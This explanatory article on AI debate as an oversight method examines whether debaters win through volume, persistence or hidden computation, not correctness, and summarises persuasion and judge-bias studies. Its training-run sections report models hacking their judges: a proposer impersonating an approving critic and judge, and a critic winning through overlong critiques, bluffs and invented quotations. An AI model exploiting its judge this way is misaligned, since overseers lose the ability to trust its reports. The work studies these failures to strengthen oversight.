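# Can a side win an AI debate by outlasting or outproducing its opponent instead of being right?

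## What is AI debate, and what would it mean to win without being right?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge (a person or a weaker AI model) reads the exchange and picks a winner. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways a weak supervisor can get reliable work out of a stronger system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to earn high ratings. This works only if the raters can tell a good output from one that merely looks good, and debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out the difference.

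A debater might persuade the judge by writing more, arguing for longer or using more computation to prepare, even if its opponent is right.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. Afterwards, a human judge decides who won, following an instruction such as "pick whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning.

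Irving and colleagues use choosing a holiday as their running example. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Strong players follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing every advantage of either place, and Irving and colleagues treat its outcome as evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. Similarly, a Go novice who cannot judge any one move can still read the score at the end of a game between experts.

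Debate depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, the hope is that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. "AI safety via debate" treats the hypothesis as an empirical matter and gives reasons to expect it in some settings. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also say how many are below half a million, and Bob names the half in which her count is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about twenty splits the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge can expose the lie by checking whether that number is prime. Bob still needs enough computing power of his own to know which half to name.

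The proposal also asks the judge to apply a different standard from ordinary debating. Competitive debaters lose credit for every opposing argument they leave unanswered. Under the proposal, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many there are. Irving and colleagues admitted that judges may find this unnatural, because they may still believe an emotionally convincing argument after seeing a weak one refuted.

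They also set two conditions. The debaters must be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger liar may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Debates must also be reasonably short, and the judge's opinion must be settled by the end. Both conditions concern resources as much as truth. The proposal's small experiment on images of handwritten digits gave each side the same number of moves.

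### Verdicts, rewards and consultancy

People can use a debate to settle a question, or they can use the verdict to train the debaters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) likewise distinguishes between catching a false statement when a model makes it and making honesty the model's best policy. The 2018 proposal was to use debate for training. Once trained, the model can answer without a debate.

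In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) turn a judge's votes into rewards for the debaters. One copy of a model proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, another copy criticises it, and a weaker judge model votes eight times. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training then makes whatever was rewarded more likely.

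This makes any bias in the judge matter more. A judge's weakness for long answers spoils one verdict in a single debate, but in training it rewards the model repeatedly, and the model drifts towards judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's systematic errors instead of through correctness. However, when one model plays both roles, neither side is consistently more capable, so any remaining advantage comes from the roles themselves, for instance if attacking an answer takes fewer words than defending it.

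*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, to test what the opponent contributes. A single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can question the expert before deciding. In the main experiment, the experts and judges were all people, and the experts had read a story that the judge could not see. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn and consultants 1,500, so a round allowed the same amount of argument in both formats. Judges reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies. The debates were only 68% as long, so the gain did not come from giving the judge more to read.

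Comparing debate with consultancy, though, makes debate look better than it is. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that beating consultancy only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that a consultant may be artificially weak when it has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to argue for (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Consultancy is still a useful comparison because it is close to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

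### Volume, endurance and hidden effort

A debater could win by using any of three resources instead of by being right. The first is volume, the number of words or separate claims a debater puts before the judge in a given number of turns. High volume uses up the opponent's allowance, since every claim invites a reply, and it also uses up the judge's attention.

Endurance is the capacity to keep arguing after the opponent or the judge would stop. Michael and colleagues name "prolonging the debate indefinitely" among the strategies that would defeat the honesty hypothesis if they worked. In their experiment, the judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Another round was therefore worthwhile for the judge only if it was expected to provide more than 0.05 bits of information (one bit settles an even yes-or-no question).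 The debaters faced no such penalty and could have continued indefinitely, so the session ended when the judge was no longer willing to continue.

Hidden effort is the computation a debater does before it speaks. It may reason at length in private, or draft many arguments and submit the one that a scoring model rates highest, a technique known as best-of-N. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, neither the judge nor the opponent sees the private reasoning, so a word limit on what a debater says doesn't limit its preparation. Hidden effort doesn't tire readers, but the computing costs money, so a debater with a smaller budget may be less prepared.

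Better information is a different kind of advantage. Experiments often let both debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, following a suggestion by Irving and colleagues that "knows more" can stand in for "thinks better". If only one debater had the text, its win would show the value of evidence. Skill is the difference that remains between two debaters with the same text, computation, and number of words and rounds. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures skill by having each debater argue both answers to every question and averaging the results, because some answers are easier to defend.

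Winning through greater effort is hard to separate from winning by being right, especially when the effort is hidden. A debater that thinks longer may find better evidence in the text, and an honest one may find the flaw in a lie. Extra resources are welcome if they help the honest side more, but the worry is that they help the dishonest side at least as much.

### The Gish gallop and the price of a refutation

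The best-known case of volume beating accuracy comes from public debates about evolution. Eugenie Scott, who led an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, coined the term "Gish gallop" in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994), after the creationist Duane Gish. She was describing a format in which the creationist speaks without interruption for 45 minutes or an hour. "There are no transitional forms" takes five words to say, but the biologist who replies has to explain what the fossil record contains and why the claim is wrong, to listeners who may know little science. After a handful of such replies, the audience is left thinking "Yeah, but" about a point nobody answered.

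Scott found radio much easier because she could stop Gish and press him on one point. For stage debates, she recommended narrow topics and short alternating turns. She based this on experience, not an experiment. She also reported that organisers filled the halls with creationist supporters, so many listeners had probably made up their minds before anyone spoke.

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini turned the same observation into a rule of thumb, now known as Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The factor of ten is not a measurement. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) applies the law to AI output and warns that machine-written solutions, including entire research papers, could overwhelm people's ability to refute them.

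Equal word limits favor a dishonest debater when false claims take fewer words to make than to refute. Suppose each side gets 200 words, and a false claim takes 20 words to make and 80 to refute. The dishonest debater can make ten claims, but the honest debater can refute only two, so eight stand. Answering all ten would take 800 words, four times the limit. Doubling the limit to 400 words doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can then make twenty claims and the honest debater can refute only five, which leaves fifteen standing. At Brandolini's ratio of ten to one, refuting a single claim would take all of the honest debater's original 200 words.

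The effect of the eight surviving claims depends on the judge. If the judge counts them, the dishonest debater wins easily. If one exposed falsehood loses the debate, as Irving and colleagues intended, the honest debater needs 80 words to expose one and can use the other 120 for the positive case. Brandolini's law and the honesty hypothesis can therefore both be true, because the law is about the effort of refuting every false claim, and the honest debater has to refute only one. This depends heavily on whether judges follow the one-flaw rule, under which an honest debater who makes one careless slip also loses. It also depends on whether anyone can find the flaw. *Debate update*, a report on tests with human debaters, describes obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

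One side can have a heavier burden than the other even when neither says anything false. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a debate in which each argument truthfully reveals one fact and the judge will hear only a fixed number of facts. Suppose an answer is correct only if ten independent conditions all hold, each has an even chance of holding, and all ten do hold. The honest debater must reveal all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any. If the honest debater has nine turns, it can reveal nine conditions, and the judge will still see even odds that the answer is correct. The paper also constructs questions on which the dishonest side can stall by revealing a fact that seems to rule out the true answer. The honest side then needs several turns to reveal the facts that explain it away. If this happens often enough, the judge reaches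 the limit and goes with a first impression.

### Weighing resources against truth

These cases suggest a test for any debate format. With the question held fixed, we can measure how much the outcome changes when resources move from one side to the other, and compare that with how much it changes when we swap which side is right.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues supply a measure for the second half of the comparison, called the agent score difference. An AI system argues for the true answer in one hearing and for the false answer in another, and each time the judge gives a probability that the answer it argued for is correct. The agent score difference is the natural logarithm of the true answer's probability minus that of the false answer's. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive value means the system does better by arguing for the truth. Measuring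 the first half of the comparison requires the same subtraction, but with the sides kept the same and the number of words, number of rounds or amount of computation changed.

Suppose two debaters are equally skilled but one has a larger budget, and the honest debater wins 90% of the time with the larger budget and 60% with the smaller. The larger budget then raises the honest debater's win rate by 30 percentage points. A dishonest debater with the larger budget wins the 40% of debates that its honest opponent loses, so being right adds 50 points at that budget and matters more than resources. If the honest debater won only 40% with the smaller budget, resources would add 50 points and being right would add 30. In general, the resource effect minus the truth effect equals 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the win rate of a dishonest debater with the larger budget, so resources matter more than truth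 exactly when that debater wins more than half the time.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, varying styles of argument instead of budgets. Their 369 human judges read AI-written debates about four detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's case to exploit a bias in the judge, using padding, jargon, fallacies or an early anchor. Sometimes they rewrote the case against the culprit, and sometimes the case against an innocent suspect. The rewriting shifted votes towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average. This is half the difference between manipulating one side and manipulating the other, so switching the manipulated side shifted votes by about 17 points.

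Being right seems to have mattered much less. Judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 63% of the votes when right and 59% when wrong, a gap of four points. The comparison is rough because the first speaker was right in two of the stories and wrong in the other two, so the gap also reflects differences between the stories. Liu and colleagues also made judges somewhat easier to sway. They picked as the rival the innocent suspect whom readers had most suspected, and they kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. The opposing side's text stayed the same after the rewriting, so the opponent could not point out the padding or the fallacy. The estimate for padding alone, the manipulation closest to volume, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

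## Does saying more persuade people and AI judges?

The clearest evidence that volume persuades comes from conversations where nobody argues the other side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well leading AI models and several groups of people changed minds in text chats. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In three of the experiments, listeners rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, adjusting for each listener's starting view.

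### AI against elite debaters

The most persuasive people in the study were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and earned bonuses for doing well against the AI. The AI still moved listeners 6.0 points further than they did. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener and what the AI would have written in their place. The AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

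A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI persuaders to a debater's length and speed, so their replies averaged 55 words and arrived after 92 seconds. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) from −1.7 to 1.6.

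Longer conversations do not explain the unrestricted AI's lead. It kept people talking for 6.5 rounds on average, against 4.7 for the coached debaters. But the restricted AI lost the whole advantage even though it kept people talking for 6.4 rounds, with a wait of a minute and a half for each reply. Every chat stopped after ten rounds at most, so the experiment can't show what happens when one side is willing to continue for hours.

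The restriction also changed length and speed together. A listener who receives 300 words at once may have less chance to think of objections than one who waits for a short reply, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this may have helped the AI. A judge who reads a finished transcript doesn't see how quickly each side wrote it, so only the part of the advantage that came from length would carry over to AI debate.

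Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring for debate than for politics, because a debate judge votes as soon as the arguments end.

### Claims, words and accuracy

If volume was responsible, it could have worked through the number of words or through their content. Listeners' ratings of their partners suggest it was the content. Restricting the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much listeners learned from it by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by roughly half as much, and listeners found the restricted AI more human.

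Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of this count accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. In a statistical model that included both claims and words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This makes sense if new information is what persuades people, since repeating a point adds words without adding a claim.

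The word limit cut the AI's words by more than four-fifths but its claims by only two-thirds. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI, or one claim every 50 words, and 350 for the restricted AI, or one claim every 30. In a debate with equal word limits, a debater that writes more concisely could still present more claims to the judge than its opponent.

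The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded no better. When the analysis included the restricted AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although the interval just included zero. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the number of claims, so something else that varies with it could explain part of the persuasive effect.

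It is also unclear why claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular listener, or listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. These would call for different replies in a debate. An opponent that knew which argument appealed to the judge could answer it. But if the length of the list impresses the judge, refuting a single item may change very little.

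Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. If listeners had discounted false claims, the accurate count should have been the better predictor, because false claims would only have added noise to the total. Listeners also seemed largely unable to tell when a partner was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the partner had lied was only 0.05.

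*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern. It had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

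Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining every feature that increased persuasion would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6, with 16.0% inaccurate. The combined AI would therefore make about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7.

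The evidence suggests that the models said false things because they were saying so much, and that the false claims were not what made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. They also found no sign that extra false claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. An honest debater with as much to say should therefore benefit from volume too. The dishonest debater's advantage would be that it can keep making claims after the true ones run out.

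### When someone argues back

All these listeners heard only one side, so both projects tested something close to consultancy. No opponent was there to raise objections that a listener facing 300 words may not think of. Under the one-flaw rule, every additional false claim would also give an opponent another flaw to point out. The listeners were also judging policies, such as whether to change a tax, and a shift in opinion about a policy isn't necessarily an error, so neither project can show that volume makes people choose wrong answers.

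AI had a much smaller advantage in a contest against human opponents. *This House Debates AI (2026)* entered a language model in Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it above the human debaters on clarity and confidence, but not on evidence or on how convincing it was. The change of opponent may explain the smaller advantage, but the persuaders, audience and measure of success also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

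The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing volume in an AI debate, because each story has a known culprit and both sides get to speak. The overall shift across the four manipulations was 8.6 points. Verbosity had the largest estimate, 11.1 points, but its interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3, so the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The other three estimates ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points, and the researchers found no evidence that the four differed. Their plan assigned only 80 of the 400 judges to debates with a verbose side, too few to measure an effect of this size precisely.

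Most of the manipulations kept the argument's plan and changed only its style, but the verbose version also added a supporting reason. The experiment therefore did not strictly isolate verbosity bias, a preference for extra length that adds no merit. Given the findings about claims and words, the extra reason could have produced much of the shift.

Keeping only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge probably made the effect larger too. The 11.1-point effect therefore applies to verbose arguments that had already swayed an AI judge, and ordinary padding may do less. However, a debater with enough computing power could screen its own arguments in the same way by using best-of-N. For that debater, an estimate based on selected arguments is more relevant.

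Recognising a manipulation may help judges resist it. Of the 88 judges who correctly identified which side had used a manipulation, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. But judges were asked about bias after they voted, so some may have called a case biased because they had already rejected it. Only 30% of judges identified the manipulating side, even when the question prompted them to look.

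### How AI judges respond to padding

Many training runs use AI judges because they are much cheaper than people. Researchers can test directly whether such a judge scores long answers higher by giving it an answer and a padded version of it.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges 50 pairs of answers, each pairing an original with a longer version. The longer version was about 2.8 times the length of the original and added no new facts, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, ranged from +0.44 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 amounts to only six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one, so Claude's preference for brevity may be slight or due to chance. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed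 a much clearer preference for longer answers.

Soumik also tested whether the judges could tell when extra length added content. Another 25 pairs each matched a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. So Llama and the Gemini models could recognise a more complete answer, but still preferred padded answers when the padding added no content.

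Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) appear to contradict this in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 AI judges on answers that language models had written to ordinary requests. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict. A correlation of 1 would mean that verdicts followed length exactly, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship. Every judge's correlation was below 0.011. The table shows the five judges that both studies tested.

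| AI judge | Preference for the padded answer (−1 to +1) | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns measure different things. The correlation study compared answers that differed in both quality and length, so it did not isolate the effect of length. A judge can show almost no overall correlation with length and still prefer the padded version when two answers contain the same facts. The padding test is more informative for AI debate, because a debater chooses how long to make its own case. The correlation is better for finding out whether length distorts the ranking of models on an ordinary benchmark.

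Stronger judges seem less easily swayed by padding. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a fixed piece of harmless filler to answers in a benchmark whose weaker answers look attractive. The measured bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to about 0.13 for the more accurate MiniMax models. These judges came from different companies, so they may differ in more than capability. But in Soumik's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more biased than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and less capable model. A debate designer would have to test the particular judge instead of assuming that a stronger one is safe.

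Reward models, which score answers during training, sometimes favor shorter answers instead. *One Bias After Another (2026)* tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using solutions rewritten at two or three times the original length. One model, based on Llama, picked the correct solution over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was shorter, but only 56% of the time when it was longer. Three others also did better when the correct solution was shorter. The fifth, based on an older type of language model called DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was longer and 50% when it was shorter. A debater trained with most of these reward models would have a reason to be brief, whether or not brevity helped its argument.

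AI judges, like people, may favor answers that contain more information. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing (2026)* examined judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They often chose the more informative answer even when it was wrong. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Such a judge would give little protection against a debater that supplied many specific details about things that were not in the image.

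Only one of these measurements, from *MTalk-Bench (2025)*, compares people with AI judges. In this test of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, people preferred longer responses by 12.9 points and AI judges preferred them by 17.3 points. Some of the longer responses may have been better, so the figures do not isolate the effect of padding. They do suggest that replacing a human judge with an AI one would not remove the preference for longer responses.

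### One long argument among several short ones

Psychologists have observed that people who talk more in a group tend to gain more influence over it, which they call the dominant speaker effect. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested for the same effect among AI models in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One model answered a multiple-choice question after reading the opinions of five others. Four tried to answer correctly, and the fifth, an adversary, defended a wrong answer. The researchers lengthened the adversary's rationale in steps, from one sentence to three paragraphs.

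Longer rationales from the adversary generally lowered accuracy more, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Accuracy fell most on questions about short passages that contained enough information to identify the right person. As the adversary's rationale grew from about 55 words to about 250, the accuracy of a mid-sized model, Qwen2.5 14B, fell from 81% to 72% on questions involving gender and from 91% to 81% on questions involving race. On difficult exam questions, its accuracy fell by less than two points in every group of subjects. Replacing one of the helpful models with a second adversary lowered accuracy more than lengthening the first adversary's rationale did, to 65% on the gender questions.

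In one example, a passage described a woman at a crisis centre as an experienced therapist who had helped a man there, and the question was who provided counselling. Several models correctly chose the woman and gave one-sentence reasons. The adversary wrote five sentences arguing that there was not enough information to tell, and the deciding model agreed with the adversary.

None of the other models in these groups could reply to the adversary, so these were not debates. Three paragraphs can also hold more reasons than one sentence, so the experiment, like the verbose condition in the detective stories, did not separate length from content. When the passage was ambiguous and the right answer was that nobody could tell, the same mid-sized model's score barely changed, staying above 99% on the gender questions however long the adversary's rationale was. Volume may therefore help a dishonest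 side most when it only has to raise doubts about an answer the evidence supports, and much less when it has to argue for something the evidence doesn't show.

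## What happens when AI systems are trained to win debates?

Padding tests measure how much a judge favors longer arguments when no debater is trying to exploit that bias. A training run shows how far a debater will exploit it when doing so is rewarded.

### Early training runs

The first training runs gave little sign of a problem with length. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes how a researcher trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for opposing answers about a text that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Debaters could quote as much of the text as they liked. The researcher planned to step in if quoting rose sharply, but it stayed roughly constant. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the judge was also learning, and its accuracy was not strongly linked to the debaters' skill. Accuracy did depend heavily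 on which debater was more skilled, so being right did not cancel out a difference in skill. The reported results stop at 50 training steps, which may have been too few for the debaters to learn to write at length.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate itself before a judge that was not trained further. The debaters again argued for assigned answers about a story hidden from the judge, this time over two turns. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and it was trained to favour one over the other based on the judge's confidence at the end of the debate. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained. Consultants, which argued without an opponent, became more persuasive after similar training, but the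 judge became no more accurate.

Training did increase one kind of volume, the number of words debaters quoted from the story, which rose by 96%. Software checked the quotations, so the extra words were genuine evidence, and the judge's verdicts became more accurate as quoting increased. But the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. The judge was 77% accurate on debates and 75% accurate when it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which allowed no replies, produced verdicts as accurate as two-turn debates. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an opponent can stop a debater from winning by padding.

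### One model in two roles

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made one side a proposer and the other a critic. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and judged whether the final answer was correct.

Each side's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, and both rewards are used to train the one model that the sides share. The judge is not trained, so a trick that works on it once can work again.

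The critic's reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. When the proposer is right, the critic can win votes only by persuading the judge of something false. The proposer eventually solved about three-quarters of the problems, so by then the critic was usually the dishonest debater.

A critic that lies can be acceptable, because only the proposer's solution matters once training ends. In a post about the project, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a motivated defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. The critic serves its purpose even when it lies, as long as the proposer still learns to give correct answers. Its lies do harm when they win so often that correct answers are no longer rewarded.

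The researchers chose mathematics because they could check every answer. In the main experiments, they used the true answers only to measure progress. In a separate run, they rewarded the model using the true answers, which showed roughly how well it could do with a perfect judge. For another comparison, they removed the critic and had the judge reward the proposer directly.

To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

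(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. Plain accuracy can make a useless judge look good. If three-quarters of the answers are right, a judge that accepts 95% of all answers at random is correct 72.5% of the time, but its coefficient is zero.

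### Critiques without a word limit

In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost all prompts. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, probably because it received almost no reward whether its solution was correct or wrong, so training no longer favored correct solutions.

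This is the clearest case so far of a side in an AI debate winning by producing more text. However, Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the length of these critiques or the critic's win rate, and they do not say whether the extra words were padding or additional objections. A judge that counts unanswered objections would respond to additional objections even if padding did not sway it.

The critic also had the advantage of going last. It could read the solution and attack its weakest point, while the proposer had to write something that would survive any critique and had no chance to reply. Kenton and colleagues see this as partly desirable, since it pushes the proposer to write solutions that are hard to attack. Length and the last word probably reinforced each other, because when the critic made many empty objections, nobody could tell the judge they were empty.

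### What changed with a limit

The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The prompt told the critic to stay within the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. It could still benefit from running over if the extra words won enough votes to outweigh the penalty. The limit was designed to balance the game by handicapping the critic, and it did not apply to the proposer's solution or to either side's private reasoning.

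With limits in place, training by debate produced a model that was better at math than the judge alone could produce. The table gives each method's peak accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 points, about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

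After the peak, the judge without a critic gave the proposer higher and higher rewards while the proposer's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers can't see the peak on a task with no answer key. They don't know when to stop training, so a plateau is much safer than a decline.

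The runs without a critic also show that a proposer can exploit a judge by writing a large amount of text. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters, one at a time, to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible in the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, wrongly assuming that letter 9 would always come first after lunch. It then wrote line after line in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge called the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

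Impersonation of this kind appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge was frozen, so this change happened because the proposer had learned to write solutions that led the judge to check less.

A critic with a word limit largely prevented this. The proposer stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. In one debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution mishandled the case where a term was zero, but the judge worked through the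 algebra and rejected the complaint.

Instructions had little effect on any of this. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because conceding lost votes. It behaved the same way under a prompt that told it to make the strongest case against the solution.

With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language. It occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Apart from removing the limit entirely, nobody tested anything longer than 150 words, so the length at which training breaks down is unknown, though it presumably depends on the judge.

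Shortening the text alone doesn't protect a judge. In one run without a critic, the researchers made the proposer divide its solution into numbered steps, each with a character limit, so the judge could check one small piece at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary run without a critic and then fell faster. In preliminary debates, using critics that did not learn was also no better than having no critic. The benefit seems to have required both a critic that kept improving and a limit on how much it could write.

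### A weaker judge and the right of reply

Kenton and colleagues made the judge depend more on the debaters by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems itself, and a proposer without a critic now exploited it very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic in a rebuttal, under the same word limit, helped further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. The stronger judge gained nothing from the rebuttal.

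The text of these debates was less encouraging than the results. When the weakened judge saw only a solution and a critique, the critic relied on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold or capitals. Adding a rebuttal did not stop the bluffing, and the proposer responded with capitals and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

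One exchange shows how a reply can help. The proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations using some calculus. The critic identified no error but urged the judge to examine a derivative carefully, which might have made a hurried judge suspicious. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and restated what it proved, and the judge sided with the proposer.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the content of such replies, because adding the rebuttal also moved the last word from the critic to the proposer. A version in which the critic spoke again after the rebuttal would help separate the two explanations.

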